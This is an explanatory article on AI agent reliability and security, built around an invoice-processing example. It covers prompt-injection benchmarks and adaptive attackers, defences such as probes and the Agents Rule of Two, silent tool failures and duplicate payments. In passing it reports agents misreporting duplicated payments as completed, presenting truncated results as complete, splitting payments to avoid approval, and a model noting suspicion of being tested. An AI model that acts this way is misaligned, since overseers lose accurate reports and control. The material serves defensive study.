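Newer results come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on new models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rates within 15 attacks, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, had a rate of 94.3%, so a company's choice of model can matter a great deal.

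Scores on different versions of the benchmark aren't directly comparable, because Gray Swan keeps adding attacks. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives a July figure of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. By September, the figure was 4.8%. The later version had new scenarios and 670 new attacks, but Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

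Developers' own tests are even harder to compare. VentureBeat found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta published results for different products on different benchmarks. Results can also vary with the route of the attack within one company's tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against attacks made directly through chat but failed more often against those that came through tools and outside content.

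### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks shows only how it handles those attacks, and an attacker whose first attempt fails will try something else. Anthropic warns that static benchmarks can give a false sense of security, so it also uses an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from earlier attempts.

It tests the model with and without added defences. One defence is a set of probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that resembles an injected instruction. Auto mode combines these probes with the classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions, so an attack has to get past both. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1. The added defences were probes alone in the first three rows and auto mode in the last.

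| Setting | Attempts | Success per attempt, no added defences | Success per attempt, with defences | Scenarios with any success, without and with defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 and 18 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 and 36 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 and 2 |
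| Using a web browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% | 0% | 10 and 0 |

Gray Swan trained the stronger coding attacker for longer, on more varied attacks, and on the same 40 scenarios it was later tested on. Real attackers rarely know the target so well, and 200 attempts might get them noticed, so Anthropic treats the 56.87% as a stress test result. Still, although the probes cut successful attempts by more than three quarters, they fully protected only two more scenarios.

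The browser result looks much better, but the test was easier. It used attacks that had worked on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode.

Much of the agent's vulnerability in the coding tests came from another of Anthropic's safeguards. When Fable 5.1's classifier for dangerous cybersecurity work blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. With the stronger attacker, this happened to about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 requests itself. It might not have resisted the attacks that the older model received, though, because the classifier may have diverted the more dangerous ones.

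Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. In early use, its cybersecurity classifier blocked about 60% fewer requests than its predecessor's, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fewer ordinary requests should therefore reach the older model.

### What training and filtering achieve

Developers commonly train a model on attacks that have worked, so that it learns to resist them. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a study by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, which found that more attacks don't always give better protection. The researchers ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith produced 7,132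 working attacks and RL-Hammer produced 4,282.

The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks. The copy trained on the larger collection followed injected instructions in 19 of 40 tasks under the attack that worked best against it, compared with 11 of 40 in the other copy's worst result. These are small numbers, and the researchers had picked tasks where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model. But the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition, since many of the attacks in the larger collection were the same few ideas in different words.

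The PIPETTE system rewards an attack tool for finding new kinds of attack and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. On a public set of everyday agent tasks, ready-made attacks worked against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The training didn't make the agent overcautious. Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks afterwards, up from 61.86%.

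Filters that block attacks can also stop an agent from finishing its work. In one test, PromptGuard, a detector that discards any document it flags, stopped slightly more attacks than PIPETTE. But the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, because PromptGuard also discarded data the agent needed. If the supplier's price notice and a hostile sentence were in the same email, such a filter would remove both, and the invoice agent couldn't explain the £500. Standard training can also leave tasks unfinished when an agent learns to give up whenever something looks suspicious.

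### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if an access check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. The attacker can search for inputs that the check gets wrong and use them repeatedly. Developers also can't prove that a model will always enforce a rule, although they sometimes can for conventional software.

Suppose an attack has a probability *p* of success each time, and an attacker sends it to *k* agents. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is

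1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With Fable 5.1's single-attempt success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who emails a thousand inboxes has about a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. They won't be fully independent, because agents that run the same model share its weaknesses. But the attacker can expect an average of one success per thousand emails either way, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

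An average can also hide scenarios where attacks succeed much more often. Without added defences, browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 2.64% of the time overall, but all 29 successes were in 10 of the 110 scenarios, where the rate was about 29%. The overall rate would understate the risk for a company whose agent does work like that in those ten scenarios.

A score of zero also does not rule out successful attacks. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real work, zero successes would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with up to about 2.7% of such scenarios being vulnerable. Models may also behave differently outside tests. Statements of suspicion about being in a test appeared more often in Fable 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

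OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security organisation OWASP still ranks it as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports few incidents so far. This is somewhat reassuring about present losses, but less so about future ones, because companies are still giving agents more access.

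### The Agents Rule of Two

Even if an agent sometimes follows hostile text, its designer can limit the harm. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of reading untrusted content, having access to private data and being able to send information out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the attacker's text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have something worth stealing and a way to send it. A designer can therefore prevent this kind of theft by removing any one of the three.

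Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule and extends the third condition to cover changes as well as messages. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change the state of something or communicate externally.

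The invoice agent has all three. It reads suppliers' emails, opens the company's contracts and ledger, and both sends messages and amends entries. Removing any one of them would make it less useful:

| Property removed | What the agent could still do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | Use records written by the company's staff, and act on them | Suppliers' emails, and the invoice itself |
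| B | Read the supplier's email and reply | Contracts, orders, delivery records and the ledger |
| C | Read everything, and draft an email and a ledger entry | The ability to send or save either without approval |

Removing C is the only practical choice here, so the clerk would have to approve the email and the ledger entry. Meta suggests a similar restriction for a travel assistant, which would need confirmation before booking travel or paying a deposit. Meta would let a research assistant browse freely, but in a sandbox without the user's saved logins. A coding agent with access to internal systems could act without constant approval if software filtered what the agent read by author.

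An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it might search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private records. It has to lose that ability first because any hostile text from the web is still in its context.

Ordinary software can enforce the rule, whatever the model decides. But the rule depends on someone correctly classifying every input and tool, and a trusted supplier's mailbox stops being trustworthy once a fraudster gets into it. Meta also accepts that some useful agents don't fit the rule, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions. When someone is available, they may approve a request without reading it, as most testers in Anthropic's experiment did with a dangerous command.

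Meta doesn't claim the rule protects against every result of an injection, and it specifically excludes misinformation in the agent's answer. The invoice agent could follow the rule and still give the clerk a draft containing the fraudster's account number. The clerk would need to check the number with the supplier, because the draft would look the same whether or not the number was right.

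## When a connected system fails or returns wrong data

An agent can reach a wrong answer even when nobody is attacking it. The delivery system may be offline, the purchasing database may hold last week's figures, or the program that connects them to the agent may drop a field. The people who run these systems can change them at any time, often without knowing that an agent depends on them.

### Failures with and without an error message

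Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, sort nine tool failures by whether the agent gets an explicit signal. Timeouts, rate limits, server errors, failed authentication, malformed responses and changed schemas all produce one. Partial data, stale values and factual errors don't, so they are silent errors. The invoice agent could meet either sort:

| Failure | What the invoice agent receives | Error message | Sensible next step |
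|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | No reply from the delivery system | Yes | Repeat a lookup, but check before repeating a payment |
| Missing tool | A notice that `get_delivery_record` no longer exists | Yes | Find another source, or tell the clerk |
| Renamed field | A rejection of `order_number`, which is now `po_number` | Yes | Correct the request and send it again |
| Expired credential | A refusal of the token | Yes | Stop until the software or the clerk renews it |
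| Partial result | The first 50 of 80 emails | Often none | Ask how many there are, and fetch the rest |
| Stale value | "Unpaid", from a copy made this morning | None | Read the live record |
| Plausible wrong value | 90 chairs delivered, when 100 arrived | None | Compare it with another record |

Even with an error message, the agent has to choose the right response. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested open models on errors that clearly called for one action, such as repeating the request, correcting it, or stopping to tell the user. After a temporary error, five of six small and mid-sized models repeated the request in at most 37% of cases, and one of them never did.

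The researchers then had software add a note to the conversation, describing the failed call and stating what to do next. On a public test of tool failures, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 points for larger ones. The note can help only when the software recognises a failure, so it does nothing for silent errors.

### How a script and an agent respond

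Suppose an update to the purchasing system renames the field `total` to `order_total`. The payment script looks for `total`, doesn't find it, and stops. The supplier waits a day for its money while a programmer fixes the script.

Now suppose the field keeps its name, but a typing error has turned the order total from £4,300 into £4,800. The script compares the order with the invoice, finds that they match, and pays £500 too much. Scripts therefore pass on silent errors too, but they do so in the same way each time, which makes the cause easier to trace.

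The agent may handle both cases better. It can read the tool's new description, find `order_total` and carry on without a programmer. It also reads the contract and the emails, so it might notice that the mistyped total doesn't fit the agreed price of £43 a chair.

But an agent may also choose a bad workaround. If it can't read the order total, it might take the £48 price from the supplier's email and approve £4,800. The clerk would then get a finished report, whereas the script would have produced an error. An agent may also respond to a failure by choosing a more powerful tool, as many did in the tests of over-privileged choices.

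Chen and colleagues tested how well agents handle failures by adding them to ten sets of existing tasks, mostly in customer service. They ran seven models on each set, and the success rate fell in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 percentage points. On one set of retail tasks, the small model Qwen3-4B fell from 56.1% to 15.8%, while MiniMax-M2.5 fell only from 64.9% to 56.1%. The test was severe because each tool call had only a 60% chance of a normal response, with up to five random failures per task. A few of the smallest falls could be noise.

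### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

An agent may fail a task because it missed the problem or because it saw the problem and couldn't solve it, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured these two causes separately. The experiment used 24 multi-step tasks from a public benchmark, in simulated systems for jobs such as travel booking, share trading and managing files.

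Each task ran under five conditions. One had no faults, and the other four each had a single fault partway through: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a silent corruption. The corrupted result kept its normal format but had the wrong content. For example, a number might change by 20% to 60%, or a list might lose an item. Later calls worked normally, and the corruption affected only what the agent read, not the underlying data.

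Six models ran every task twice under each condition, for 1,440 trials. Two of them repeated the whole set with an extra line in the prompt, which brought the total to 1,920. Kraishan excluded 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred, mostly because the agent never called the affected tool, and analysed the other 1,694.

A separate language model read what each agent wrote after the fault and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The model wasn't told which trials contained faults. On 92 trials that Kraishan also coded by hand, its judgments matched Kraishan's 85.9% of the time.

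| Condition | Agent treated the result as a problem | Ended in the same state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials across the three explicit faults. The rates for the three faults were almost identical, although one requires a retry, another a corrected request and another a new plan. The agents seem to have responded to the error message itself.

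The 58.8% figure for silent corruption probably overstates how many wrong values the agents caught, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of the fault-free trials where the call had succeeded. If they raised false alarms at the same rate in the corrupted trials, they detected only about 44% of the corruptions.

The last column of the table compares the final state of the simulated systems with the state the same model reached without a fault. Two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Of the four faults, only a missing tool clearly lowered that rate. If Kraishan had expected every trial to match a single clean run, all four would have looked far more damaging than they were.

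This measure covers only changes to the systems, so it makes silent corruption look harmless. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user has changed nothing in the account. The same error would do more harm with the invoice agent, which would write the wrong figure into the ledger.

The six models formed three pairs, each with an ordinary model and a reasoning model from the same family. Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. They treated the faults as problems 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models did, and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two kinds of model did not reliably differ in how often they recovered.

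The gap in noticing was clearest for Qwen3, at 16.6 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 it was 6.2 points, but that result depended on the method of analysis. For DeepSeek it was 4.0 points, which could be chance. DeepSeek's reasoning model also wrote some tool calls as ordinary text, so they never ran. Three pairs are too few for a general conclusion about reasoning models, but the experiment gives no reason to assume that they're safer when tools fail.

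The extra line in the prompt was an instruction to the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. It had no effect. Under silent corruption, they reported a problem in 60.6% of trials without the line and 59.6% with it.

None of the six models is among the strongest of 2026, and newer ones may notice more problems. Kraishan also capped each trial at 15 tool calls, and 27% of trials reached the cap. Kraishan counted a problem as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it.

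### Noticing, refetching and repairing

Newer models also struggle with silent errors. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 167 cases from nine e-commerce workflows that companies had already deployed. In one of their examples, a viewer mainly watches local football videos, one of which mentions blockchain-based fan tokens. A tool that used to summarise the viewer's interests as "local sports" returns "blockchain" after an update.

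In Kraishan's experiment, each agent encountered the fault at a different point in its own work. Zhang and colleagues instead gave every agent the same recorded history up to a chosen result. They made three versions of this history, in which the result was correct, plausible but wrong, or an obvious failure. The agent then had up to 25 steps to finish the task, and could get the correct value by calling the original tool again.

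| Result in the history | Agent noticed a problem | Agent completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Not applicable | 71.6% to 82.7% |
| Obvious failure | 46.8% to 59.4% | 50.7% to 56.4% |
| Plausible but wrong | 20.8% to 33.6% | 27.7% to 40.3% |

The ranges run from the lowest of the ten models to the highest. The researchers say silent errors roughly halved success. On average, the models kept 41.6% of the success rate they had with correct values, so the loss was slightly more than half. Claude Opus 4.8 kept the most, at 52.6%.

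Most agents failed at the start because they didn't notice the error. An agent counted as noticing only if it identified something wrong and did something about it. This is stricter than Kraishan's measure, and the errors were chosen to be believable, so the lower rates don't mean that these models were worse at noticing errors than Kraishan's.

Agents that noticed a problem caused by a tool often didn't call that tool again. Those that did completed the task 65.5% of the time, compared with 38.7% for those that didn't. The second call may not explain the whole difference, because the agents that made it may also have been better in other ways. Such calls were rare, occurring in 147 of at most 1,670 runs.

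Agents sometimes gave bad answers even after they got good data. Some replaced the recovered evidence with a rule of their own. One recovered two separate topics and merged them, although the task said to choose one. Others used the corrected information but added claims it didn't support, such as how long someone had watched a video.

Categories that were too broad or too narrow did the most damage. Agents noticed these errors only 9.9% of the time and kept 18.0% of their normal success. They noticed wrong numbers 34.2% of the time. A wrong number may conflict with another figure, but an agent can tell that the category "blockchain" is wrong only by considering what else the person watches.

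The researchers used a language model to judge the consequences of the errors, and by that measure 87.4% would have changed the result, such as which product to recommend. Other wrong values don't affect the outcome. For example, an average viewing time of 77 seconds instead of 64 makes no difference if the rule only requires more than 60.

They also tried adding a separate step in which the model assessed whether each tool result was trustworthy. Three models detected more errors and called the original tool more often, but completed only slightly more tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 detected more errors but completed no more tasks. A separate step seems to change behaviour more than the single line in Kraishan's prompt did.

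The benchmark contains no stale values, because an agent can't recognise one without some evidence of when the record was last correct. The results are optimistic in one respect, because a second call could return the correct value in every case Zhang and colleagues tested. If the invoice agent reads a payment record that hasn't updated since this morning, it will get the same wrong status however often it repeats the call.

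### Where silent failures begin

In many cases the agent never had the information it needed. For *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for agents. They looked for calls that seemed to succeed but returned incomplete or ambiguous information with no warning.

In ToolUniverse, an agent requests data by calling a wrapper, a small program that presents a database to the agent as a tool, much as an MCP server does. The wrapper calls the database's API, its interface for other software, and the API reads the database. Information can be lost at any of these steps.

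The researchers examined 15 biological databases in detail. They used a language model to compare the databases' documentation, websites and interfaces and find possible failures. They then tested these with an agent and checked the outcomes by hand. Of 198 test cases, they confirmed 91 as silent failures. They traced 52 of these to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and only a few to the agent's interpretation. The most common problem was missing data or fields.

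For example, the website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells. Its API leaves these predictions out, so an agent using it can't know that they exist. The API of ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, includes a field showing which laboratory reports count towards a variant's overall classification. The ToolUniverse wrapper drops that field, so an agent using the wrapper can't tell which reports count.

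When data is missing, an agent can make the problem worse by presenting what it has as complete. Singh and colleagues describe an API that returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then reports as "the records". They found that their agent usually disclosed obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a wrapper might have cut off the results.

The agent also misinterpreted some data. ChIP-Atlas, a database about how proteins bind to DNA, gives a score on a logarithmic scale. The agent received the correct score but described it as a general measure of confidence.

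The 91 failures don't show how often ToolUniverse fails, because the researchers selected databases and tests that looked likely to have problems. They also compared each database with its API and wrapper, so they were bound to find more gaps there than in the agent's reasoning. Still, the missing fields limit what better models can achieve. If the wrapper removes a field, the model has to find the information elsewhere or do without it.

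### How errors accumulate

A long task gives errors more chances to occur. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is *pⁿ*:

| Success rate per step | All 6 steps succeed | All 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 73.5% | 7.7% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.4% | 95.1% |

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish the six-step invoice task without an error about 94% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 60% of the time.

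Steps are rarely independent, though. Suppose a run has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If all the failures occur together because the ledger is offline for one run in every hundred, 99% of runs have no failure. At the other extreme, if no run ever has more than one failure, half of all runs have one. The chance of a clean run can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 99%, depending on how the failures cluster.

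Clustering helps in that calculation, but it makes checks less useful. Two agents that each miss 10% of errors independently will both miss only 1%, but if they use the same model and misread the same records, they may both miss nearly 10%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together, and warns against simply multiplying their separate reliabilities.

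A single wrong value can also cause errors in several later steps, even when those steps work correctly. If the delivery record wrongly lists 90 chairs as received, the agent will claim too much from the supplier, enter the wrong dispute in the ledger and misinform the clerk. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single part of the system appears to have failed.

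*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) shows that the original error can be hard to find even in a single tool call. If a model picks the wrong tool and then fills in that tool's arguments, the final error may be about the arguments, although the first mistake was the choice of tool. In 15,456 tests of single calls, the models had the most trouble when the researchers altered what the tool returned.

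If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent detects and repairs a fraction *r* of its failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). With 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, repairing 90% of failures raises the chance of a successful run from about 60% to 95%. Repairing 25% raises it to only about 69%.

The lower figure may be closer to the truth for silent errors, since Zhang and colleagues' models detected only 21% to 34% of them and didn't always repair the ones they detected. Both calculations also assume that a repair never causes a new error.

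### Repeating the same task

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define a measure of this called outcome consistency:

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of tasks, and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task t. The researchers ran each task five times. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times.

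Two agents can have the same success rate but very different consistency. An agent that completes the same six of ten tasks on every run and always fails the other four has a consistency score of 1. An agent that completes each task three times out of five scores 0.04. Both succeed 60% of the time, but only the first agent's results show a company which jobs to assign it.

An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent is good. With five runs, an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average, so scores near 0.2 indicate almost no consistency.

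Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks. Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of actions from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this may be because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

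They combined consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on the research tasks. However, more recent models were better at estimating how likely they were to succeed.

Most models coped well when the researchers injected technical faults such as failed API calls, but many did worse with reworded instructions. This fits Kraishan's finding that agents usually respond to explicit errors. The tests didn't focus on silent errors, so they provide little evidence about them.

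The study used only two sets of tasks and one agent design for each, so the results may differ for other kinds of work. The researchers also point out that consistency matters less when a person reviews the work, as with a coding assistant, than when the agent acts alone.

### Paying the same invoice twice

Some failures leave the agent unsure whether its action has taken effect. Suppose the company now lets the invoice agent make payments, and the agent instructs the bank to pay the supplier £4,300. The bank makes the payment, but the network drops the confirmation. The agent receives a timeout, assumes the payment failed, and sends it again, so the supplier receives £8,600 in total.

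*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes the problem as a gap between the response an agent receives and the effect its action had. It recommends checking whether the action took effect before any retry. The check has to cover the whole result, because a ledger entry may exist but lack the amount.

Strong models often already check whether an action succeeded before they retry it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, social media and similar work, with instructions to perform each action exactly once. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, the six leading models duplicated it only 0.5% of the time, because they checked before retrying.

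The check fails if the original request is still on its way. Suppose the agent looks at the bank's records one minute after a timeout and finds no payment. If the request was lost, the agent should pay again, but if it is waiting in a queue and goes through ten minutes later, a second payment would be a duplicate. The records look the same in both cases, and Li proves that no amount of checking solves this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay.

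With delayed requests, the same leading models duplicated the action 56% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so least often, at 25%. When the network delivered one request twice, the rate was 74%, although the agents had seen no error that would prompt a retry. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so a person reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

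Engineers solved this problem for ordinary software long before there were AI agents. The program attaches an idempotency key, an identifier for the intended action, to its request:

```json
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_payment",
            "arguments": {"invoice": "INV-881",
                          "amount": "4300.00",
                          "idempotency_key": "pay-INV-881"}}}
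```

The bank stores the key with the outcome of the payment. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the original outcome and doesn't pay again. This works whether the agent retries after a lost confirmation, the first request arrives late, or the network delivers a request twice.

In Li's tests, most actions didn't originally accept a key. When Li added a key option to every action that needed one, agents used it 98% of the time, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting up to an hour before checking gave a correct result 84% of the time and took about 50 simulated minutes per task, compared with 94% and a minute and a half when software attached keys automatically.

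The remaining duplicates came from agents that didn't use the key consistently. When agents retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries produced a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two retries, the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both produced a duplicate.

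An agent can also bypass the key by switching tools. Suppose the bank's payment tool times out and the agent tries a card payment tool instead. The card company hasn't received the bank's key, so it treats the request as new. The agent could also log in to the bank's website through a browser and fill in the payment form, which may have no place for a key. Li didn't test switches between payment services, but a service can't recognise the repeat if it doesn't receive the original key.

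Training might encourage this mistake. Chen and colleagues' framework teaches agents to switch to an equivalent tool when the usual one stays blocked, which is sensible for a lookup. But in their simulations, a call that times out never takes effect, so switching can't cause a duplicate. An agent trained on such examples could learn to treat a timeout as proof that nothing happened, even though a real bank might have processed the request.

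Automatic retries in the surrounding software carry the same risk. When Li had the software silently repeat failed requests without keys, the share of runs that did everything exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Li recommends that the software keep one key for each intended action and replace any new key the model generates.

A payment script can easily do this because all its payments go through one piece of code. For the agent, the company would need a shared record of each invoice that every payment tool must check and mark before sending money. If the record shows a payment with an unknown outcome, the tool should not make another until someone confirms what happened to the first. The browser would need the same check, or the agent could still pay the supplier twice through the bank's website.

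## Why rules written in advance stop being enough

The requirement that every payment tool check a record before sending money is a rule written in advance. It prevents a second payment of the same invoice whatever the agent decides, and companies will still need rules like it. But rules that constrain an agent do a different job from rules inside a script, and they are much harder to make complete.

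### Rules that produce behaviour and rules that limit it

The payment script does only what its rules specify. It compares the supplier, the order number and the total because a programmer wrote those comparisons. An agent's behaviour comes from its model, and the rules around the agent only limit that behaviour. A rule that a person must confirm payments above £1,000 doesn't determine whether the agent pays £900, or to whom, or why.

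This matters most when an author forgets something. The script never changes a supplier's bank details because nobody wrote code for it to do so. If nobody writes a rule about bank details for the agent, the result depends on the default. The agent can change them if it may do anything that no rule forbids. Letting it do only what a rule permits prevents this, but also blocks any useful action the author forgot to permit. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing by default in 1975, and that is still the safer choice because a forgotten rule then causes a delay instead of an unwanted action.

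### How scripts fail

Scripts need a lot of upkeep when the work changes. In 1981, the computer manufacturer DEC began using a program called R1, later XCON, to configure its systems. The program applied rules of the form "if these conditions hold, take this step", and an early version had 772 of them. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years, that about half of them changed each year, and that the program was becoming harder to change. At that rate, DEC's staff were changing about 60 rules a week.

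Wright (1993) calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback, and cites DEC's estimate that 40% to 50% of its product knowledge changed each year. The estimate comes from Bachant, who co-wrote the 1987 paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. DEC responded by organising the rules better. Soloway and colleagues were evaluating a new version that might be easier to maintain, written in RIME, a language for writing rules.

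An accounts office changes more slowly than a computer maker's catalogue, but it still receives invoices that its script has no rule for, such as those that cover two orders, arrive as crooked scans, or put the total in a new place. A well-written script sends these to the clerk's queue, so a missing rule usually means more work for the clerk.

The company gives the agent the invoices in that queue. These are the cases that the people who wrote the script didn't foresee or didn't think worth a branch, and whoever writes the agent's rules now has to set limits for them. This is easier than writing the script in one respect, because a limit can be broader than a procedure. A rule against paying more than the order total applies whatever the reason for the difference. But a broad limit will also block some correct payments.

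### No fixed program to inspect

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app usually has a narrow purpose, so its developer can choose from Android's list of permissions and show the chosen ones to the user at installation. A reviewer can then read the code to see why the app needs each permission. An agent has no such developer to choose its permissions and no such code to review, only a user's request, which may change.

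The difficulty is smaller for some agents. The invoice agent's tools are ordinary programs that a reviewer can read, and if none of them can send money abroad, the agent can't use them to do so. The reviewer can work out the limits of what the agent could do, but not which of those actions it will take, in what order, or with what details. Those limits are narrow for a tool that fetches delivery records, but a tool that runs any command on a computer lets the agent do almost anything the computer can do.

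Ordinary programs can also be too large to review thoroughly, and many load extra code while they run. But a company can test a payment script and run the same version tomorrow. Even if it keeps an agent's model and tools unchanged, a new email may lead the agent to take a sequence of actions that no test included.

### Permissions that depend on the task

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent working on GitLab. The user first tells it to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". A policy with the least access for this task lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and gives it nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which needs different access:

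| Access | To comment on issue 745 | To summarise issue 745 |
|---|---|---|
| Open issue 745 | Yes | Yes |
| Write in its comment box | Yes | No |
| Open other issues | No | Perhaps, if issue 745 depends on them |
| Anything else in GitLab or the browser session | No | No |

An administrator could grant both sets of access from the start. But the agent could then post comments while reading what other people have written, and a hostile sentence in the issue might get it to post something.

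Changing the permissions between the two requests avoids this, but a person or program has to choose the new ones. By then, the agent's context already contains text from the issue page. The same hostile sentence could manipulate a program that used the whole context to choose permissions. Clearing the context first would be secure, as the researchers note, but the agent would lose the information it had gathered.

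Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable, and whether authorisation policies can change during use, for example when an agent gets new tools. The request for comments suggests that NIST considers these questions unsettled, though answers may already exist.

Fixed permissions suit an agent that only compares invoices with delivery records, because it needs nearly the same access every time. The company could divide the invoice work among several such agents, each with a short list of permissions. Each list would be easier to review, but the agents could still affect one another.

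### Permitted actions with a forbidden result

Suppose the agent can now make payments, and a person must confirm any payment above £1,000. The company owes the supplier £4,300. If the agent sends five payments of £860, nobody has to confirm any of them. The agent might do this without any bad purpose, for example because the payment tool rejected the full amount. A script with the same permissions would split a payment only if a programmer had written code to do so.

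The company can close this gap by applying the limit to the total paid on each invoice, but someone has to think of it first. An agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs of tools, which a reviewer might work through, but 9,880 possible sets of three. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn in their guidance that agents may chain tools in sequences nobody anticipated, which can turn a minor error into a major one.

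Some combinations of permissions involve several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that an agent with no access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. An agent may also influence another agent that has the access it lacks. A review that checks permissions one at a time can miss both cases.

Parisel proposes mapping these influences at design time. Let W(U) be the things agent U may write and R(V) the things agent V may read. U can influence V through a shared resource if this set isn't empty:

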